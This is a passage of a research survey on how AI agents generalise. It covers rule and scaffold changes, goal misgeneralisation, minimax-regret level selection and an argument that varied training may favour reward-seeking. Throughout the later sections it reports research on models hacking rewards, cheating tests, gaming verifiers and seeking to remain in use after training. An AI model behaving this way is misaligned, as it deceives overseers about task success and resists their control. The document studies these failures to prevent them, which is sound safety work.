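Changing the rules, unlike changing names, also changes the right action. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares how well supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning handle rule changes. In one task, a card game, the player must use arithmetic to combine four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt includes the new values.

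Suppose the hand is a king, two fours and a six, and the target is 24. Under the training rule, a king counts as 10, so the answer is 10 + 4 + 4 + 6. Under the test rule, a king counts as 13, so that sum comes to 27, and a correct answer is 4 × (13 − 6) − 4. A model that has memorised the king's training value will write down the first sum and fail.

Their other task is to follow directions through city streets. The model learns to turn by compass direction, such as "north", and must then use relative commands, such as "left". This is more than renaming, because "left" means north only if the agent is facing east. The results for the text versions of both tasks, in per cent, were:

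| Test with the changed rule | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, hands solved | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation, steps correct | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

Imitation made the model worse at the changed task than it was before training, while reinforcement learning made it better. But the gain in the card game was small, and the reinforcement learning runs started from a model that had already needed some fine-tuning to produce answers in the right format.

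*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) offers a different explanation. In its experiments on the card game and Sokoban, much of the failure came from training with an instruction that never changed. If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, the model can ignore that rule and still answer correctly. When the researchers varied the instructions during training, imitation also generalised to unseen instructions, with no loss on the original ones. Varied instructions were not enough for harder problems, such as larger Sokoban grids, but imitating worked reasoning as well as answers helped. With both changes, imitation matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines.

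The two papers' findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. The training method made a large difference in Chu's experiments with a fixed rule, but much of that difference disappears when the instructions vary, as the loss calculation for tool names would predict. Reinforcement learning also does not fully prevent memorising when the prompt is fixed. The agents that Aissi and colleagues trained this way did worse when the same information arrived in another format. Varying what the agent should read seems to matter more than the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning. PIPE does not settle this, because Gu and colleagues trained all their agents by imitation with fixed names.

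### When the scaffold changes

The scaffold, the program that passes text between a model and its tools, sets the system prompt, the list of tools, the call format and how much of the conversation the model sees. Swapping it changes all of these together. Similarly, the small average gains that Xi and colleagues found in transfer between environments reflect both a new task and a new interface, and success rates alone don't show how much of the difficulty comes from each.

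The Chinese company MiniMax ran into the problem while training its M2 model for agent work, according to its *Aligning to What?* (2025). The team first assumed that an agent would generalise if it trained on enough different tools. Benchmark scores rose, but performance plummeted when they moved the model to another scaffold. They concluded that tools were only one of the things that had to vary, so they revised the training data to also vary the system prompt, the user's request, the files and services the agent works with, and the tools' responses. M2 then did better than they expected in internal tests with obscure scaffolds.

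The developer is describing its own product and gives no figures. It also doesn't say which of the five kinds of variation helped, or how much of the improvement came from more and better data.

According to the company's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), M2 learned research and office tasks by imitating recordings of several stronger models working in scaffolds that the team had deliberately perturbed. The team sampled every finance and spreadsheet task in more than one scaffold and mixed in slide-making tasks that used alternative software libraries. For reinforcement learning, MiniMax built a system that treats everything outside the model's own text as part of the environment, including any program that shortens or rewrites the conversation. The system can therefore train the model inside a scaffold without access to the scaffold's internal workings. MiniMax reports validating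 the design with hundreds of scaffolds and thousands of call formats.

One step in this pipeline reduces the model's dependence on its prompt, which function masking increases. When a model builds applications to produce training data, it receives detailed guidance on design and working habits. MiniMax then deletes parts of that guidance from the prompts that M2 trains on, so that M2 learns to behave as though the instructions were there. Both methods can be useful, because a model should probably test its code without being told to but should not assume that a tool is still called "click". The designer has to decide which parts of the prompt the model should learn as habits and which it should read each time.

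An agent can also fail in a new scaffold because it loses information it needs, even if it has not memorised any wording. M2 writes out its reasoning between actions and relies on seeing that reasoning again later. MiniMax attributes many of the performance problems that users reported to scaffolds that discard this reasoning, as scaffolds built for simpler models often do. In the formal model, such a scaffold shortens the history $h_t$ on which the policy depends. Training with varied scaffolds can teach an agent to write down what it will need in a place the scaffold preserves, but it cannot teach the agent to use text the scaffold has discarded.

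## Levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy

The fifth agent in the toy shop buys the most-reviewed product of the requested type. It could learn to handle new names, new rules and a new scaffold and still keep this preference, because the most-reviewed product is still the right one in every training task. It could then buy the wrong jacket when the right one has fewer reviews.

### The coin at the end of the level

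CoinRun, the platform game that Cobbe and colleagues built to study the effect of the number of levels, has the same weakness because its coin always lies at the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these generated levels, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still handled the obstacles and enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

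The skills transferred because every training level has different obstacles, and an agent that cannot deal with them loses reward. But the coin is always at the end of the level in training, so an agent that heads for the end instead of the coin loses no reward.

The raw success rate is misleading because a moved coin often lies on the agent's route anyway. In *CoinRun*, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving past it, so the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

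Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, which PPO had trained alongside the agent's policy. The critic predicted much higher returns at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to its predictions. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent continued through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's prediction typically peaked just before the wall. The reward was for the coin, but the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the policy had learned to move right.

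The agent may not represent the coin at all. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied CoinRun agents that could ask an expert for help. Methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin, in which case it could not reveal that the coin had moved.

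When Langosco and colleagues randomised the coin's position in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much less likely to run past the coin in the test. Randomising it in a larger share of levels helped more.

### Variety that leaves the proxy intact

More variety helps an agent learn the intended goal only if it breaks the correlation between that goal and the proxy. If pursuing the proxy earns full reward in every training level, it also earns full reward in any mixture of those levels. In the toy shop, a designer could add a million requests, random error pages, advertisements and new button names, and an agent that buys the most-reviewed product could still earn full reward. It would lose reward on a task in which the most-reviewed jacket leaks.

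The variation that separates a goal from a proxy can be easy to overlook, such as the length of an episode. In one of the games that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples in 200-step episodes, even after they had destroyed the monsters. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this without new maps or objects, because those episodes included times without monsters.

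Even negative feedback may not help if the agent never needed it in training. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order and trained alongside a partner that visited them in the correct order. When they replaced the partner with one that always used a wrong order, the agent followed it and received repeated penalties. The agent could see its past rewards, but following the partner had always worked during training.

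A small break in the correlation may not be enough either. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. As they enlarged the region, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. When the cheese is within a square or two of the corner, heading for the corner is still nearly right.

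When training does not separate two goals at all, the result depends on which is easier to learn, and this is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with similar mazes, in which shape usually mattered more than colour.

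Brown and Young's results also suggest that the timing of the variation matters. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, 96 of them in two stages with a goal object for each stage. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. Scores fitted to some pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the others, so the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Features that earned reward in the first stage still attracted agents after the second, even when the second goal did not share them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

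By analogy, an agent that already follows review counts may learn little about waterproofing from later tasks in which the two still go together. This is a reason to include, from the start, tasks that separate them. But the analogy is loose, because Brown and Young used their second stage to teach a different goal, not to correct the first.

### Distinguishing levels and two objectives

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn these observations into a theory. Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the intended goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The regret is the shortfall from the best possible policy:

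$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has regret greater than $C$. In the toy shop, suppose the most-reviewed jacket is blue and within the price limit but not waterproof. Buying it earns 2/3, while buying the right jacket earns 1, so the regret is 1/3 and the level is $C$-distinguishing for any $C$ below 1/3.

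Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and $\beta$ the share of deployment levels that do. The dangerous case is $\alpha$ near 0 and $\beta$ near 1, where the agent rarely meets such levels in training but almost always meets them in deployment.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two training objectives. The usual one, as in domain randomisation, is the highest expected return on a fixed distribution of levels. The other is minimax expected regret. An adversary, which is a procedure for choosing levels, picks the distribution $\Lambda$ that is worst for the current policy, and training minimises the regret there:

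$$\min_\pi \max_{\Lambda} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[G(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

Suppose that 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, and that a proxy-seeking policy gets a return of 0 in those levels and 1, the maximum, in all the others. Its average training return is 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce this policy. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, its average return there is 0.

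Under minimax regret, the adversary would respond to the same policy by choosing only distinguishing levels, where the policy's regret is 1. A policy within 0.01 of the minimum must have regret of at most 0.01 against every choice of levels, so it earns at least 0.99 in deployment if every level there is solvable.

### The two theorems

The first theorem generalises the bad case. Let $\varepsilon$ be the gap in average training return between the policy that training finds and the best possible one. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training is optimal for the proxy in deployment, and falls short of the best return there by more than $\beta C$. A proxy-seeking policy loses no return in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, and so at most $\varepsilon$.

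The theorem shows only that this can happen. Other policies also fall within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, including ones that pursue the intended goal, and the theorem does not predict which policy training will find. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a similar result for goals that a training environment leaves ambiguous, and that result also establishes only a risk.

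According to the second theorem, every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The theorem assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so an ideal policy could act perfectly in every level and have no regret. The minimax regret is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has an expected regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst distribution, and hence at most $\varepsilon$ on the deployment distribution.

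Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum on every possible distribution must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret. Anyone who wants protection against all shifts therefore needs a policy with near-minimax regret, whatever training method they use.

The guarantee is strong partly because its premise is demanding. Both theorems use the same $\varepsilon$, but it is much harder to come within 0.01 of the optimum in the worst levels than on average. The adversary also has to find those levels. If its choice falls short of the highest regret by some amount, the guarantee weakens by about the same amount. Experiments are needed to show whether real training comes close enough.

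### How an adversary finds rare levels

An adversary that chooses the levels in which the agent earns least will favour impossible levels, because every agent does worst in those. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a maze game, the agent could not reach the cheese in about 80 per cent of the levels that the adversary kept, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary training levels. The agents became incompetent in every kind of level. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because no agent can do well in an impossible level, so the regret there is zero.

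Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a method based on this idea, called PAIRED. They train a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the main one, the protagonist. Both play the levels that the adversary builds. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average:

$$\text{regret} \approx \max_{\tau^A} U(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\left[U(\tau^P)\right]$$

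where $U(\tau)$ is the return in episode $\tau$. Training rewards the adversary and the antagonist for raising this number and the protagonist for lowering it. A level that both agents solve scores zero, as does one that neither can solve, so the adversary has to build levels that are difficult but possible. As the protagonist improves, the levels have to become harder.

PAIRED may fail to find levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy. If both agents have learned to run to the end of the level, they both miss a moved coin, so the estimated regret is zero although the true regret is high. Whether this happens depends on how differently the two agents learn.

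Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two later methods, which keep a store of levels instead of training an agent to build them. In prioritised level replay, the adversary sometimes draws new levels from the ordinary training distribution and estimates the agent's regret on them. At other times it picks high-regret levels from its store, trains the agent on them and updates the estimates. In the version they used, the agent learns only from stored levels.

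Rare levels can accumulate in this way. If 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing, a batch of 256 contains two or three. An agent that pursues the proxy fails them, so their regret is high and they stay in the store, while levels the agent has mastered drop out. After 100 batches the adversary has drawn about 256 distinguishing levels. If it has kept them all, they make up 6 per cent of its store of 4,096. It replays them more often than the rest.

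Replay can only select levels that have already been drawn. In ACCEL, the adversary also makes small random changes, such as adding a wall, to levels that the agent has just trained on, and keeps the new versions if their regret is high. This can turn one level that distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy into many.

### Results in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with domain randomisation in three games about a mouse in a maze. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent as reference points, and tested the agents on levels from the distinguishing generator.

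| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

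Below these shares, agents trained with domain randomisation still did well in the usual levels. In the distinguishing levels they were good at reaching the corner or the dish, so they had kept their skills but were pursuing the proxy.

The agents failed despite having some relevant experience. In Cheese in the Corner, they trained for 200 million steps, in batches of 256 mazes with 128 steps each, or about 1.6 million mazes in total. With $\alpha$ at 1 per cent, the corner was usually the wrong place to go in roughly 16,000 of those mazes, but the agents still learned to go there.

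The regret-based methods chose distinguishing levels more often than chance in almost every case, and this was usually enough to correct the goal. In Cheese in the Corner, they all succeeded with $\alpha$ at 1 per cent, and some succeeded with much less. The strongest combination was ACCEL with exact regret values, which the researchers calculated by solving every maze. It did well in all three games at every positive $\alpha$ they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

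Prioritised replay could not help when there were no distinguishing levels for it to find. ACCEL also failed in this case in the main experiments, because the researchers had restricted its edits so that they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When they allowed edits that moved the cheese at random, ACCEL worked even with $\alpha$ at zero. The designer doesn't need to know the proxy in advance, but the training process must be able to produce levels where the proxy and the intended goal differ.

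The two regret-based methods took about twice as long to run as domain randomisation, because only about a third of the play updates the agent and the rest is used to estimate regret. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation gradually overcame the proxy with longer training at an $\alpha$ of 0.1 per cent. But at lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

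The thresholds of 1 and 10 per cent depend partly on how the agent's input is encoded. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers deliberately made the dish easier to learn by encoding its position six times and that of the cheese only once. When they encoded each of them once, domain randomisation was fairly robust even at small values of $\alpha$. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore no guide to how many distinguishing levels another task needs, especially if its proxy is very noticeable.

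Good average scores could also hide local failures. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese in each free square of one maze in turn, some agents failed to collect it from certain squares. None of the methods reliably produced the perfectly robust policy that the theorem describes.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

Outside simple mazes, nobody can calculate the best possible return in every level. The more realistic estimate in these experiments subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. This works well if the agent sometimes reaches the cheese by chance, because one such episode raises the maximum and gives the level a high priority from then on.

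In Keys and Chests, such luck is rare. Suppose an agent wastes time collecting keys in a distinguishing level and always opens just one of the three chests. Its true regret is nearly 2, but its estimated regret is zero. In an ordinary level, where it can also open at most three chests because there are only three keys, the same agent opens 2.5 chests on average and has once opened all three. Its estimated regret is then about 0.5, so the adversary chooses the ordinary level.

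The numbers are invented, but the experiment failed in much the same way. With the realistic regret estimate, the adversary did not favour distinguishing levels in this game, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. ACCEL also did worse than prioritised replay, probably because its greater freedom to edit levels let it follow the bad estimates further. With exact regret values, ACCEL did well in the same game.

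Other researchers have reported the same weakness and are working on better regret estimates. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for a learned model's error in predicting the next state. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) found that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels and proposed a replacement that did better, especially in larger environments. Neither method was designed to deal with proxy goals.

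*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability instead of regret. Learnability is high when the agent sometimes solves a level but has not mastered it. A common score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's probability of success. This is sensible for teaching skills but could work poorly for correcting a goal. An agent that always pursues the proxy fails distinguishing levels every time, so $p$ is zero and the method doesn't select the levels the agent needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet tested learnability against goal misgeneralisation.

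### What the guarantee assumes

The second theorem covers only levels the adversary can choose. If no available level separates the proxy from the goal, minimax regret has no advantage. Levels that separate them are easy to build in a simulated maze, where the designer only has to move the cheese. They are harder to build if the proxy depends on something the designer cannot safely or easily change, such as whether the agent is dealing with real customers.

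The reward also has to be right in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may go wrong in just such unusual cases, and selection by regret would make the consequences worse. Suppose the matching agent in the toy shop meets a task in which the checker wrongly rejects the right jacket and accepts the junk listing. The agent earns nothing, although a return of 1 is possible, so its measured regret is as high as it can be. The adversary would then replay this task again and again until the agent learned to buy junk. (An agent that pursued the grader's approval for its own sake would do well in both kinds of task, so levels with a correct reward can't expose it.)

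A wrong reward is a realistic concern for language agents. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters into text versions of small grid worlds, where the visible reward differs from a hidden reward that represents what the designers want. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between the two rewards because the models settled on high-reward strategies before they had found safer ones. Prompting the models to explore and assigning credit more finely did not solve the problem.

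The theorem also assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, which is rarely true for a language agent. Suppose two customers ask for "a jacket for my father" in identical words, but one father wants blue and the other red. The agent cannot ask which colour to buy, and the wrong one earns nothing. Whatever its policy, its regret will be at least 1/2 on one of the two tasks. Minimax regret then gives the agent no incentive to improve on any task where its regret is already below 1/2, so it does not discourage buying the leaky jacket, which has a regret of only 1/3.

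Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for such cases, in which the permitted loss grows by the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst levels and in deployment. Here that would add as much as 1/2, making the guarantee nearly useless. They suggest refining the objective so that training continues to reduce regret in other levels once the worst cases cannot improve. In the shop, letting the agent ask which colour the father likes would also help.

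### Distinguishing tasks for language agents

Once a designer knows that an agent picks the most-reviewed product, they can add tasks in which that product fails the request. A simple way to do this is to assign review counts at random. But real tasks contain many other regularities that an agent could use as proxies, and a designer will not think of them all. A program that edits tasks at random, as ACCEL edits mazes, might break some that nobody has noticed, as long as it can still compute the correct answer after each edit.

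In programming, an obvious proxy is to make the tests pass. If the tests match what the user wants, a task can't distinguish an agent that pursues this proxy from one that pursues the intended goal. *SpecGuard* (2026) calls tasks whose tests contradict the intended behaviour "conflicted tasks" and looks for them before any agent has attempted them. A model reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification of the intended behaviour in the proof language Lean. If that specification and a formal version of the tests cannot both hold, Lean produces a certificate of the conflict. An earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, creates conflicts by corrupting the tests.

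Such tasks can test an agent, but training on them would be dangerous under the usual reward. If the agent is rewarded for passing the tests, a conflicted task rewards the proxy and punishes the intended behaviour. To correct the agent's goal, the designer needs a second grader that scores behaviour correctly on the tasks where the tests are wrong.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built *Countdown-Code*, a small environment of number puzzles, to measure cheating. It checks both whether the tests pass and whether the answer is mathematically correct, so the same design could supply the correct reward in tasks that separate the intended goal from a proxy. Models learned to cheat when as little as 1 per cent of the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning contained cheating, and the cheating returned during later reinforcement learning.

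A checker can also fail to separate two goals without being obviously wrong. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that learned through reinforcement learning to satisfy a checker while avoiding the reasoning the task was supposed to require. If the checker accepts answers produced with or without that reasoning, adding more tasks with the same checker does not help.

### Experiments on language models

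There is little direct evidence on language models. In an early example, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of a dialogue about arithmetic. Each expression contained exactly two unknown variables, so the model had to ask for their values before answering. It also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The examples were consistent both with asking only for missing information and with always asking something first. Because they were part of the prompt, the result is about in-context learning, not training.

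In grid-world tests by Arghal and colleagues, a useless key attracted a language model. These tests also involved no training, so they do not show how training tasks might prevent such distraction.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) ran the closest training experiment in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They added misleading patterns to 10 or 90 per cent of the training data for three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one dataset, only the good answers to questions about a passage contained an irrelevant date. They compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and KTO, two methods that learn from judgements of good and bad answers, and trained 162 models across nine datasets.

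Accuracy often fell as the share of misleading data rose, but in some mathematics tasks it hardly changed or increased. DPO and KTO did better in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on most of the questions about passages, with accuracies of about 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.30 to 0.34 for DPO and KTO.

Part of the explanation may be that a model could follow many of the patterns and still answer the test correctly. An answer with an unnecessary date can still be right, for example, so accuracy does not show whether the model has learned to value dates. In a distinguishing test, following the pattern would make the answer wrong. One of the datasets comes close to this, because all its preferred responses were "no answer". Accuracy on it fell sharply as the share rose from 10 to 90 per cent. In any case, the models gave single answers rather than acting in an environment,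 and none was trained with reinforcement learning on a task reward.

None of these language-model experiments uses regret to select training tasks, and we found no 2025 or 2026 study that does so to prevent goal misgeneralisation. Chen, Li and colleagues let a model choose its own training grids, but those grids did not separate a proxy from the goal. The evidence that regret-based selection can correct an agent's goal therefore comes from small networks in mazes.

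The method should be easier to apply to language agents in one respect, because many of their tasks come with a verified solution. The best possible return on these tasks is known to be 1, so the regret is the agent's failure rate. This removes the main problem in Keys and Chests. But a high failure rate usually means that a task is hard, not that the agent has the wrong goal. Suppose 1 per cent of tasks are distinguishing, another 30 per cent are beyond the agent's ability, and the agent fails them all. An adversary that picks at random from these failures will choose a distinguishing task only about 3 per cent of the time.

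Even a well-chosen task teaches the agent nothing under GRPO if all eight attempts in a group follow the proxy. Suppose the agent checks whether the jacket is waterproof in 5 per cent of its attempts and otherwise buys the most-reviewed one. On tasks where the most-reviewed jacket leaks, about a third of the groups then contain at least one attempt that earns more than the others. If such tasks make up 1 per cent of training, about one group in 300 pushes the agent towards checking. Raising their share to 30 per cent increases this to one group in ten. If the agent never checks, the designer has to get it to try checking, for example with a demonstration.

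## Why varied training can also favour reward-seeking

An agent that works out how each shop scores purchases and buys whatever scores well would cope with every change described so far, including new requests, renamed buttons and random error pages. It would buy the right jacket if the grader checks the product, but the junk listing if the grader reads only the listing's text. This is reward-seeking, which means that the agent chooses actions by what it believes the grader rewards instead of by what users or developers want.

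Reward-seeking is distinct from cheating. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering how it earns reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker can behave well as long as its grader is good.

### The selection argument

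Varied training weakens strategies tied to one environment, as designers want, because training in other environments doesn't reinforce them. Every update can reinforce a strategy that works everywhere. Reward-seeking, which means finding out what the grader rewards and then doing it, is one such strategy, because every training environment has a grader. Varied training should therefore favour reward-seeking over strategies tied to one environment.

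Suppose training spreads 1,000 updates evenly over 100 environments. A trick that works in only one of them is reinforced about 10 times, and a general strategy up to 1,000 times. Suppose also that each update adds 0.01 to a strategy's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of attempts that use it to attempts that don't. If both strategies start in one attempt in 10,000, the trick ends up in about one in 9,000 attempts in its own environment. The general strategy, if reinforced all 1,000 times, ends up in 69 per cent of attempts in every environment.

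If all 1,000 updates had been in a single environment, the trick would have done just as well as the general strategy. With a fixed computing budget, variety holds back tricks that work in only one environment, without speeding up the general strategy. The same effect may help explain why, in experiments by He, Chen and colleagues, agents trained on eight code repositories did better on new ones than agents trained on variants of one.

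The figure of 1,000 is a maximum, because it assumes that what the model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) includes this carry-over in an equation for how reinforcement learning changes a language model. Without its correction and noise terms, the probability of an attempt $\tau_i$ at prompt $Q$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta \pi(\tau_i \mid Q) \approx \eta\, \pi(\tau_i \mid Q)\, \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{Q'} \sum_j \pi(\tau_j \mid Q')\, K_{ij}(Q, Q')\, A_j$$

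where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts and $A_j$ is the advantage of attempt $\tau_j$ at prompt $Q'$. The factor $K_{ij}$ measures how strongly an update on one attempt affects the other. If only a tenth of each update carries over between environments, the general strategy gets the equivalent of 109 updates instead of 1,000. Its odds then roughly triple, instead of growing 22,000-fold.

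### Doing the task also works everywhere

The argument is missing a premise. Doing what the user asked also works in all 100 environments, so every update can reinforce it too. If it gets as much reward as reward-seeking in every environment, training favours neither, and the ratio between them stays roughly the same.

How often each motivation appears at the start therefore matters a great deal. A model that has first learned from good demonstrations may try to do the task in nearly every attempt and rarely think about its grader. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that the reward function can only evaluate motivations the model tries out.

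Ease of learning could favour either reward-seeking or pursuing the intended goal. Thinking explicitly about reward might help a model search for better methods and apply lessons from one environment to another. But wanting to fix a bug might focus the model on the bug itself, which is usually where the solution lies.

Graders can also reward behaviour that their designers did not intend. Suppose 10 of the 100 graders have a flaw that reward-seeking exploits. Reward-seeking then gains on the intended strategy in about 100 of the 1,000 updates. At 0.01 per update, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 2.7. After 10,000 updates it has grown by a factor of 22,000, so a rate of flaws that does little harm in a short run can do much more in a long one. This assumes that reward-seeking never does worse than the intended strategy in the other 90 environments. If the model misjudged the grader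 equally often in those environments, and lost as much each time, the two effects would cancel out.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the argument from reward-seekers to fitness-seekers, which are models that pursue any simple goal close to what training selects for. One model might seek a high reward for the whole episode, another might seek a high return for its current action, and a third might try to remain in use after training, even if it earns less reward by doing so. When GRPO gives every action in an episode the same advantage, the first two behave alike and training cannot distinguish them. A collection of narrower motives that happens to earn high reward could also survive training. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

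### A toy model of the race

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the hypothesis into a small mathematical model. It sorts every attempt into reward-seeking or not, so the expected reward in one environment is

$$R = p\, s_r + (1-p)\, s_l$$

where $p$ is the share of reward-seeking attempts, $s_r$ is their average reward, and $s_l$ is the average reward of all other attempts, which the post calls local skill. Reward-seeking spreads while $s_r$ is higher than $s_l$. Meanwhile local skill improves with practice, and once it catches up, training stops favouring reward-seeking.

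Adding environments can let reward-seeking win out over local skill. If reward-seeking carries over fully between similar environments and local skill doesn't carry over at all, training on $N$ environments makes reward-seeking spread $N$ times as fast, while local skill improves no faster than before. The critical diversity is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins out. In simulations with up to 10,000 environments, where similar environments shared more of what the model learned, the critical diversity was higher when reward-seeking was rarer at the start, and the relationship was nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

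A rough calculation suggests where the line comes from. Under plain gradient ascent, the log-odds of reward-seeking rise at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)(s_r - s_l)$, which is roughly proportional to $p$ when $p$ is small. A strategy that starts half as common therefore needs about twice as many environments.

Real training may depend less on how common a strategy is at first. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of the form

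$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \kappa\eta\, g$$

where $L$ is a behaviour's log-odds, $g$ is its reward advantage over the alternatives in within-group standard deviations, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. With the constant fitted on one run, a version of this equation for the reward itself predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Here the growth rate need not shrink when a behaviour is rare. To reach half of all attempts, a strategy that starts at one in a million needs only twice the total push of one that starts at one in a thousand. In the toy model it would need about a thousand times as many environments.

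The toy model also assumes much of its conclusion. It assumes that reward-seeking has a higher average reward at the start and transfers at least as well as local skill. It has no separate category for a general habit of doing the intended task, so that habit counts as local skill. If the habit transferred as well as reward-seeking does, extra environments would speed up both. The post presents the model as a source of hypotheses and proposes testing it on small language models, where researchers can measure both skills and transfer.

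Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, is more empirical. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the framework on real models and in more than one reinforcement learning pipeline.

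The framework predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Doing the intended task also works across environments, so the prediction does not determine which of the two strategies would prevail. Even if the framework matched measured trait rates well, that alone would not confirm the prediction for the largest training runs.

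### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model act the same way whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work reliably, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. The researchers instead fine-tune the model on invented articles and textbooks that treat the preference as fact. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. For a feature $f$, such as comprehensions, the measure is

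$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

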